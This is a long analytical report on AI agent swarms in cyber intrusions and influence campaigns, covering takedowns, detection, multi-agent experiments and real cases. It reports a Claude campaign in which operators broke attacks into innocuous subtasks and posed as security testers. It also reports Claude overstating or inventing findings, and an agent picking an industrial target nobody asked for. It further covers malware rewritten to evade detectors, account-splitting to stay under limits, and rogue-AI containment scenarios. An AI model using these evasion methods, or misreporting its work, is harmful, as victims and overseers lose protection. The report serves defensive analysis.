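Police have to take down some criminal services more than once. StealC, a program that steals passwords, was among the targets of an international operation in June 2026, in which authorities froze money and servers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Police had to act against it again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

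These recovery times are probably too long to apply to AI agents. A swarm's operator may only need to open new accounts and load a saved plan, whereas a botnet's operator has to infect thousands of machines again. Rebuilding a swarm could take an hour or a month, depending on what the agents need and who supplies it.

### What a swarm has to be supplied with

A swarm of agents is more exposed than a botnet in one respect, its need for computing power. Bots need little and run on their victims' electricity, but every step an agent takes uses an expensive model on hardware that somebody has to pay for or steal. The table lists the main supplies, with rough judgements of how long a supplier would take to cut each one off after deciding to.

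| Supply | Who can cut it off | Time needed | How the operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The company that sells the model | Minutes | Another company, stolen accounts or a downloadable model |
| Computing power | Cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Another cloud company or hijacked servers |
| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | Minutes, if it knows which ones | Buying or stealing more |
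| Network access | Hosting companies, domain registrars, proxy services | Hours to days | Other proxies, or addresses kept on a blockchain |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Hours to days | Stolen cards |

Deciding on a botnet takedown usually takes far longer than carrying it out. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but the seizure came only in March 2026. One of its domains kept giving out server addresses for about eight days afterwards. An AI company doesn't need a court order to close a customer's account, so it can move much faster than the police if it knows which accounts to close.

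The suppliers already have some practice working together. The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and nonprofits for their help against Aisuru and the other three botnets. Those thanked included cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean, the login company Okta, PayPal, and an organisation that takes charge of malicious domains. An agent swarm would depend on most of the same kinds of business.

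Credentials are probably the hardest supply to cut. The two operations against StealC and other malicious software found about 33 million stolen logins, although some may have been counted twice. Each login stops working once its owner changes the password, but somebody has to find and warn the owner first.

Network access matters because thousands of logins from one data centre look suspicious. A swarm's operators can hide this by sending their traffic through a proxy network, which makes it appear to come from ordinary homes. The FBI and Google took down one such network in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). A few days earlier, Aisuru's operators had begun using their bots to install proxy software on other devices in the same homes. Although a hijacked television can't run a capable language model, an agent can use it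 to connect from a household's internet address. Botnets may therefore come to supply agent swarms with network access, in which case taking down a botnet would also weaken the swarms that use it.

### Noticing many small accounts

A supplier that looks at accounts one by one may miss a swarm. If an AI company investigates any account making more than 1,000 requests a day, an operator who needs 200,000 a day can stay below that threshold by dividing them among 1,000 accounts, each making 200.

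But lowering the limit risks cutting off innocent customers. Suppose the company has 100 million accounts and a program that detects all 1,000 accounts belonging to the swarm, but also wrongly flags one innocent account in 10,000. It will flag about 11,000 accounts, and only one in 11 will belong to the swarm. Closing them all would cut off 10,000 innocent customers.

The company can do better by looking for connections between flagged accounts. They may share a payment card, contain nearly identical instructions, or have been opened within the same hour. A careful operator can vary all of these, but it is harder to disguise traces of the coordination itself, such as many accounts working on one victim's network, or a password found by one agent that soon appears in fifty other accounts. An operator who forbids agents from sharing what they find, in order to avoid detection, gives up much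 of the benefit of a swarm.

This kind of search requires the company to store and scan what its customers write, which some business contracts forbid. Security firms that test a client's defences with many agents will also look like attackers, so the company would need to verify who they are beforehand. If the operator splits the swarm evenly among five AI companies, each company will see only a fifth of the activity.

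Closing accounts one at a time shows the operator which behaviour gave each one away, and lets the remaining agents take over the work. An AI company may do better to watch until it knows most of the accounts and then close them together, as the police do with a botnet's servers, though the swarm could do serious damage in the meantime. AI companies have already banned accounts behind particular campaigns, but a ban stops an operator only until they find another model to use.

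### Models that nobody can take back

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to close and cannot see what the agents are doing. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

The value of a ban therefore depends on how much worse the best downloadable model is than the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to put the gap at about three months as of 3 December. The leading open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one was about six months behind. An estimate for cybersecurity by the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), is more relevant to break-ins. If that gap is still the same size, an operator banned from every closed model in December 2026 could switch to a downloadable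 model roughly as capable at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models were in May or June.

That delay may still be useful. If a new closed model can find a whole class of software flaws, defenders with early access have about half a year to fix them before attackers can find them with a model that nobody can switch off. But the delay helps little at the many organisations that take longer than that to install fixes.

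An operator who runs a downloaded model still depends on some suppliers. The largest models need servers with several data-centre chips, and most criminals would have to rent or hijack these servers. Cloud companies are then the main suppliers who can stop the swarm, although they may see only that a customer is running a model, not what the model is doing. A government with its own data centres can run the swarm without cloud companies.

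If a swarm runs on an open model, defenders can download it too, find out which false instructions and decoys fool it, and prepare these before an attack. The same instructions and decoys could then work against every copy in the swarm, unless the operator has retrained the model.

### Drastic options

If nobody can cut off the supplies one by one, a government might consider cutting them off for everybody. Vermeer (2025) assessed three ways of doing this for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed an extreme case, where an AI outside human control has spread, or will probably spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and he considered only measures the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

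One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion's pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on computers is very uncertain, partly because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

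Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examines three methods:

- The large companies that carry most long-distance traffic could all stop announcing their routes, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Washington would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably foreign.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
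- Workers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 cables, including planned ones, and private connections bypass many of them.

An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, public safety and the control systems of factories and power stations. It would contain the AI, but people would still have to find and remove it without the internet.

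The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power it needs. Others would find it and delete it. They might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but it is speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be too independent for people to control.

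None of this makes sense against a swarm that a criminal or a foreign state has sent to disrupt a port. Shutting down the internet would do far more damage than the swarm. Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, though he thinks they would probably be better where the targets are known. These smaller measures would need agreements made in advance, because a government that starts negotiating with foreign cloud companies during an attack will probably be too late.

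### What the companies have agreed to do

OpenAI published an open letter in August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. TechInformed later counted more than 150, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into the month before.

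The signatories recommend that every organisation treat its defences as an urgent matter for its leaders and fix the most dangerous weaknesses first. Security companies should share information about attacks and measure how quickly they contain them. Governments should pay for the defence of hospitals, water utilities and others that cannot afford it, and "impose costs on attackers". AI companies should provide money, training and access to their models, and make sure people can trace agents' identities.

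Signing commits a company to very little, because the letter has no deadlines, sums of money or penalty for doing nothing. Many of the signatories also sell the AI and security products that it recommends, which is a reason to want firmer promises from them, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

Traceable identities would be the most useful of these measures against a swarm. If every agent carried a signed record of the account that started it, a bank under attack could tell the AI company which account to close. But an operator running a downloaded model can omit the record. The bank would then have to refuse agents without a signed record, which works only where it can tell agents from people.

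The letter also lacks a procedure for closing one operator's accounts at several companies at once. A swarm divided among five AI companies can lose its accounts at one and continue operating through the other four. Companies would need to exchange evidence within minutes, including payment details and victims' names, and agree on how certain they must be before acting. Sharing evidence would also help governments establish who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

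## Experiments that compare many agents with one

Suppliers can weaken a swarm by limiting its computing power, and defenders by cutting its coordination channel. Which measure does more damage depends on whether, and why, a group of agents does better than a single agent.

A group of agents may do better than one because it uses more computing power. Ten agents use about ten times as much as one, and a single agent might do as well if given that much. The group may also do better because its members are diverse, so that one finds what the others miss, or because they coordinate by dividing up the work, sharing what they find and checking each other.

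Experimenters can separate the effects of computation, diversity and coordination by changing one at a time. Giving a single agent more computation shows what computation adds. Replacing identical agents with different ones, while keeping the number of model calls the same, shows what diversity adds. Letting agents communicate without increasing the total computation shows whether coordination helps enough to justify the computation it uses. Comparing a team with a single agent that has less computation mixes all three effects. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) says that almost every reported gain from teams comes from such a comparison.

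### One attacker or four

*SwarmLeak*, from November 2026, compares many attackers with one on an equal budget in an attack on confidential information. It uses 24 fictional workplace chats in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each, a victim agent can look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name and date of birth. The victim is allowed to discuss the work but instructed not to post any of those fields. The attackers are agents that pose as colleagues and try to get the victim to post them. The 24 chats cover 12 work situations, each in two versions, one where everybody has equal rank and one where the first attacker leads the team.

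The victim faces either one attacker or a swarm of four. The swarm's members share a private chat, and an overseer agent chooses which of them speaks next but gives no advice. The single attacker and the swarm may each use 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the swarm's total includes its private chat and overseer. The model GLM 5.2 played every attacker and the overseer. The researchers tested five victim models, running each chat once with each of seven persuasion strategies. Each victim model faced one attacker in 168 runs and the swarm in another 168.

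| Victim model | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Fields leaked, one attacker | Fields leaked, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

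The swarm did not do better against any of the victims. Two of them leaked almost every time and two almost never, so the number of attackers could make much difference only against GPT-OSS. The gap of 14 percentage points there is unlikely to be chance with this many runs. The figures for fields are weaker evidence against swarms. Each run ended at the first leak, so these figures measure how much the victim gave away in a single reply. Four attackers that each asked for part of the record would score badly even if they were about to get the rest.

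The strategies ranged from time pressure to offers to swap information. Swarms caused leaks more often than single attackers in only two of the 35 pairings of victim and strategy, each time by one run out of 24. The largest differences favoured the single attacker. When attackers steered GPT-OSS towards recommending the disclosure itself, one attacker succeeded in 20 runs out of 24 and four attackers in 11. When they presented the disclosure as a routine handover, one attacker succeeded in 15 runs and four attackers in six.

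*SwarmLeak* pools its results across all 24 scenarios, so readers can't tell whether swarms do better in a hospital than in a law firm, or how much the attackers' rank matters. Rank could explain part of the single attacker's advantage, because in half the scenarios the single attacker was the victim's boss, while three of the four swarm members were the victim's equals.

The experiment also tested only one, rather restrained kind of swarm. All four attackers used the same strategy, none could invent an emergency, and the researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The budget counted the chat history again every time an agent reread it, which puts a group at a disadvantage. A budget in dollars would have reduced that disadvantage, since AI companies often charge much less for text that a model has already processed.

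Even so, it is fairly clear that a hospital would gain more from testing its own agent against one persistent attacker than from looking for collusion, and that cutting the attackers' private channel would have protected nobody. Adding attackers changed the share of runs with a leak by at most 14 percentage points, while the share ranged from zero to 99 per cent depending on the victim model.

### Central, peer-to-peer and independent teams

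Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of ways to organise a team, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools and an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Peer-to-peer agents debated until they agreed. In a central team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the tasks and each team's change relative to that rate.

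| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Peer-to-peer team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

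Teams also had fewer tokens to reason with on each turn. A single agent took about seven turns per task and a centrally coordinated team about 28, so the same 4,800 tokens allowed roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven agents and a stronger model did best with fewer. Across all tasks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

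Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, but this is only a rough guide. Peer-to-peer teams gained slightly on office tasks, although the single agent was well above that threshold. On the sixth kind of task, working at a computer's command line, the single agent succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, yet central teams did 19 per cent worse. The command-line tasks are the closest to an attacker's work because some involve security, but each configuration attempted only 20 command-line tasks.

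An intrusion probably includes both kinds of task. Searching a thousand machines for a weak one can be split among agents as easily as reading company filings. Getting from a weak machine to the data behind it is more like the Minecraft task, since each step depends on the result of the one before, and extra agents may get in the way.

These results also bear on the military advice to attack a swarm's communications. In web research, peer-to-peer teams succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time and teams that couldn't communicate about 21 per cent, which suggests that cutting communications could greatly reduce a swarm's success. In financial analysis, however, teams without communication still succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, far more often than a single agent. The comparison with a disrupted swarm isn't exact, because the independent teams had never planned to share information. Agents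 that lost contact halfway through could also stop acting as a team, and a single agent with the whole budget succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time in web research, nearly as often as the peer-to-peer teams.

Other experiments with equal budgets mostly favour the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts, when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. They attribute this to agents in a team sending each other summaries, which can omit information that a single agent would still have.

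Dylan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of three, in which a planner set goals, an executor acted and a critic commented. A program first rewrote the instructions for both sides to improve them, using the same number of model calls for each. The single agent then succeeded on 75.4 per cent of 134 simulated household tasks and the team on 76.9 per cent, which is no real difference, although the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The program's final instructions for the planner and critic were blank. But all three roles used the same small model, which may be too weak to play them differently.

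None of these experiments measures speed or the ability to keep working after losses, which may be a swarm's main advantages. If the work divides well, a hundred agents can use up a budget in far less time than one agent, which matters when the victim's analysts are an hour behind the attack. The experiments have no defender who shuts agents down, so they can't show how well a group continues after losing members.

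### Copies and mixtures

Diversity has a clearer benefit than coordination, at least on exam-style questions. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had groups of two to 16 agents answer questions on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, either by voting or after a debate. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. With voting, 16 identical agents got 65.3 per cent right, while two agents with different models and different assigned characters got 67.7 per cent.

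Most of the gain came from using different models. The best score for voting groups of identical agents was 65.5 per cent. Giving copies of one model different characters, such as a mathematician or a careful logician, raised it only to 66.0 per cent. Using different models raised it to 71.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 76.9 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the mixed groups, because the score for identical agents is an average over three models, while a mixed group can include the best of the three.

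Their explanation is close to the arithmetic of repeated attempts, except that the number of agents gives way to K, the number of independent lines of reasoning in the group. If each new line has a probability α of uncovering something the others missed, then:

share of the uncertainty that remains ≤ (1 − α)ᴷ

Yang and colleagues estimate K from how similar the agents' written answers are. K is 1 if the answers are all the same and equals the number of agents if they have nothing in common. On a set of science questions, K averaged about 1.2 for identical agents and only 1.5 for the most varied groups, so even the varied groups reasoned very similarly.

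For a defender, this is evidence of correlated failure that is hard to hide. An operator probably can't remove the shared weaknesses of a thousand copies of one model by giving them different job titles.

Voting does understate how much an attacker gains from using more agents, though. An attack succeeds if just one agent in 16 breaks into a computer, whereas a group vote would reject a right answer that only one agent in 16 had found.

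### Teams that look for software flaws

Dotterrer and colleagues describe early hacking experiments in which teams of specialised agents did better than single agents on unfamiliar software flaws. For a while, this made teams the obvious design.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to teams of agents. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares systems that automatically test software for flaws, and three of the six best were single agents. On easy challenges, most single agents did about as well as the strongest teams.

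Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, asked how much of the success of published agent teams was due to their design. They gave general-purpose coding agents 104 practice websites with deliberate flaws. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, solved 70. MAPTA, a published system in which a coordinator works with specialised agents, had solved 80 with the same model. That is a real advantage, but Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA, and it has security tools that Codex lacks.

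A second Codex run also solved 70, but not all the same ones. Together, the two uncoordinated runs solved 81, matching the organised team, but they cost about $55 and the team cost $21. In this case, organisation seems to have saved money rather than opened up targets that a single agent couldn't reach.

The table gives the cost of one pass and the cost per website solved. The number of websites solved is an average of two passes, except for MAPTA.

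| Agent and model | Solved, out of 104 | Cost of a pass | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 55.5 | $11.93 | $0.21 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 52 | $12.00 | $0.23 |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 80 | $21.38 | $0.27 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | $27.71 | $0.40 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 83 | $50.49 | $0.61 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | $69.53 | $0.72 |

Failures cost more than successes because an agent that is making no progress keeps trying. When Codex ran GPT-5.5, successful attempts cost 43 cents on average and failed ones cost $3.47. A well-secured target thus costs the attacker several times as much as a weak one, but still only a few dollars. The test targets were single websites with no one defending them, so real targets would cost more.

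### What more computation buys

Harder tasks need much larger budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than such tests usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that those attempts cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At that average price, the 200,000 tokens in *SwarmLeak* would cost about four cents, so few real attackers would have to choose between one agent and four because of cost.

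Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, which is much less than an army gains from doubling its numbers under Lanchester's square law. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. Halving a suspicious customer's budget would then lower the customer's chance of success by only about five points, so closing the account would work much better.

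Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 attempt works 30 per cent of the time, each success costs about $33. Cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It rises again when the budget is very large, because agents that have already made a fatal mistake keep spending. A careful operator would set a budget between these extremes, stop each agent when it reaches that limit, and start another.

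The best way to divide a budget between longer attempts and more attempts depends on the task. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that in programming contests, separate attempts solve more problems per dollar than an agent that keeps revising its work. But contest problems are short, whereas each new attempt at a long intrusion has to repeat the early steps. This may be why AISI found that long attempts were worth paying for.

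AISI has also found that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Extra computation barely helps when feedback is missing or late. Defenders control some of that feedback. A honeypot that appears to have been breached, or a login page that doesn't explain why an attempt failed, might waste an attacker's computation, however much the attacker has.

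### Weak agents in place of a strong one

One pass with GPT-5.5 costs about as much as two and a half passes with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 websites. GPT-5 solved 81 in two passes, so to match GPT-5.5, a third pass would have had to solve 15 of the 23 websites it had already failed on twice. GPT-5 costs less per success only because it succeeds on the easier targets.

The gap is wider on long attacks. AISI tested seven models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Using ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, but even a gain that large would leave GPT-4o below three steps.

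Kim and colleagues tested centrally coordinated teams on web research and found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This held for models from all three companies. If the same is true of intrusions, a swarm would suffer more from losing strong workers than from losing a strong coordinator.

*ANet Patu-1* (2026) makes the boldest claim for weak swarms, concluding that a network of varied, cheap agents is worth more than copies of a much stronger model. But it calculates that worth with a formula for the value of being connected, and the five copies of the strong model received only a generic brief. The result gives very little reason to expect that a crowd of cheap agents could break into a network that a single strong agent could not.

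However, cheap agents can also be capable. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on security work and found that a downloadable model could match the strongest closed ones at less than a tenth of the cost, if it had enough turns. That won't hold for every task. British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) placed the downloadable model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. Where it does hold, an operator can have both numbers and skill, running ten capable agents for the price of one that uses a top closed model.

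## Intrusions and influence campaigns directed by people

In real campaigns, unlike in the experiments on practice websites, victims defend themselves and operators choose targets for a reason. In the main cases investigators have described since 2025, a person set the goal and AI agents did much of the work.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

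The operators built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password, and handed them to sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This worked until the attack had lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to attack, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan.

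The estimate measures effort, not importance. Two minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government agency may matter more than four hours of scanning. Experts also told Breaking Defense (2025) that people still had to write the most sophisticated malware for the hardest targets.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. That checking limits how far a campaign can grow. If each intrusion needs five minutes of review for every two hours of agents' work, one person can supervise 24 intrusions at once. If false leads lengthen each review to half an hour, the same person can supervise only four.

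Defenders can add to the false leads by planting fake passwords and documents. This uses saturation against the attacker, whose human operators have limited attention. It will stop working if operators let agents check each other's results and no longer approve each step themselves.

Within a single intrusion, these agents were a swarm in the broad sense because they divided the work under a coordinator. Across the 30 targets, they look more like one operator's tools running side by side. Claude kept a separate record for each target, and Anthropic does not describe agents at one victim learning from agents at another. Cutting communication between the intrusions would therefore have achieved little, whereas closing the accounts stopped all the work that depended on Claude.

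### A water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, to study the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

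The intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords, and revised it whenever something failed. The techniques were already public, but the time needed to turn them into working tools fell from days or weeks to hours.

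The intruder doesn't seem to have planned an attack on the water system. After getting into the utility's office network, they told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the industrial equipment, and judged it a valuable target although nobody had asked it to look for one. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems.

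This was one intruder using two companies' models for different jobs, not a swarm. Nothing in Dragos's account suggests that many agents were sharing what they found. The defence that worked was an old one, a password the attacker couldn't guess.

Dragos says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure, and that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems. These statements are fairly credible, since Dragos sells industrial security and would gain more from raising alarm. But the case weakens the common method of identifying an attacker by asking who would want to harm the victim, because the agent picked out the control systems for an intruder who had shown no earlier interest in them.

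### Campaigns closer to a swarm

In July 2026, hackers used AI agents against government agencies in Taiwan. They compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

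The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack from the agents' workspace. SecurityBrief Asia reports that different agents had different tasks and routes into the network, and that the system carried on when the defenders closed one route. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of up to eight sub-agents each. This was a small swarm with something like the dispersal that military writers describe, so the defenders needed to close several routes.

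Sources disagree about how much of the attack people carried out. SecureWorld calls it fully autonomous, but Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined agents with manual work. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), the security researcher Cris Thomas says, "There's still a human in there somewhere." Somebody had to choose the victim and set the objective.

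Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that routinely ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group targeted about 50 organisations. One of its programs searched network equipment for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new lead agent could take over if a defender shut one down.

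Sometimes, however, a person still does the most damaging part. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent found targets and started attacks without supervision. The confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand.

### Could agents make cyberattacks strategic?

None of these campaigns changed the course of a conflict. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official in charge of cyber policy, thinks agents could make attacks that do so practical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that governments have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, for limited effects, although they have long described them as strategic. He gives three reasons: attackers can't confidently predict what an attack will do, complex secrecy rules hinder them, and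 they have too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to affect all three, but mainly the shortage of experts.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests the shortage is real. Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks as the attackers used up what they had prepared, according to an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Just Security. Agents might have let Russia keep preparing new attacks while it carried out the ones it had ready.

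Some evidence also suggests that the shortage is easing. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Two members of the group that ran agent swarms were undergraduates.

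The strongest doubts concern the other two limits, especially prediction. An attacker with more hackers, human or artificial, can break into more ports but is no better at predicting how long each port will stay closed or how its staff will respond. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Maschmeyer argues that automation adds uncertainty to operations that are already uncertain. People can step in to prevent errors, but the attacker then loses the speed that made automation attractive. He therefore expects AI to change the most ambitious state operations least, because they depend on deception and staying hidden.

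The passwords that Claude invented in 2025 support his point about errors. His point about exposure looks weaker after a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a known state group. The campaign's agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. If one could, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Detection is a smaller setback for an attacker who can replace a tool automatically, although it can still reveal who the attacker is.

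States may also hold back from strategic attacks because they fear retaliation, and having more hackers doesn't remove that fear. Just Security attributes the rarity of serious escalation partly to careful human control. Agents make restraint less reliable, because an operation that spreads further than its operator intended could look like a deliberate attack on military systems.

Sulmeyer's argument is strongest for attackers who want widespread disruption and care little where it happens. It is weaker for a state that needs to close a specific port in a specific week, because expert labour is only part of what that requires.

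### How false personas could fake agreement

An operator who attacks public opinion doesn't need to break into anything. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of false personas could make an opinion look much more popular than it is, and that this appearance would itself change people's minds. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. One operator creates thousands of lasting personas.
2. The agents map who talks to whom on a platform, join communities that seem receptive, and adopt each one's slang and concerns.
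3. Personas in communities that normally disagree start to express the same opinion. They also like posts that support it, which makes it look more popular.
4. Readers see what appears to be independent agreement across political lines. Because people often follow their peers more than the evidence, some change their views.
5. Real people repeat the opinion. The agents measure which versions get a response and spread those.

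Suppose 40 people in a local forum are evenly split over a proposed wind farm. If 20 fake personas join the opponents, opposition appears to rise from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, although none of the 40 people has changed sides.

Using many accounts helps an influence campaign, whereas in *SwarmLeak* four attackers did no better than one at getting confidential data out of an AI agent. Readers count 20 accounts as 20 opinions if they believe the accounts are independent, but they count one account that repeats itself 20 times as one. The swarm's power therefore depends on hiding that its accounts are connected, and a defender can remove much of it by exposing the connection.

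Schroeder and colleagues point out, however, that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to distrust the real ones. They also describe swarms that harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, and others that fill the web with false material so that future AI models will learn from it. A pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda already appears to do this. It has few human readers and publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains.

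The main defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose all have weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge.

| Defence | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant detection | Platforms look for unlikely patterns of coordination, and outsiders audit the results | Swarms can learn to imitate real grassroots movements |
| "AI shields" | Users see a warning on posts that probably come from a swarm, and can hide them | Swarms can file false reports against real people |
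| Stronger proof of identity | Cryptographic checks let people post anonymously after proving that they are real | Many people have no identity documents, and criminals can hijack verified accounts |
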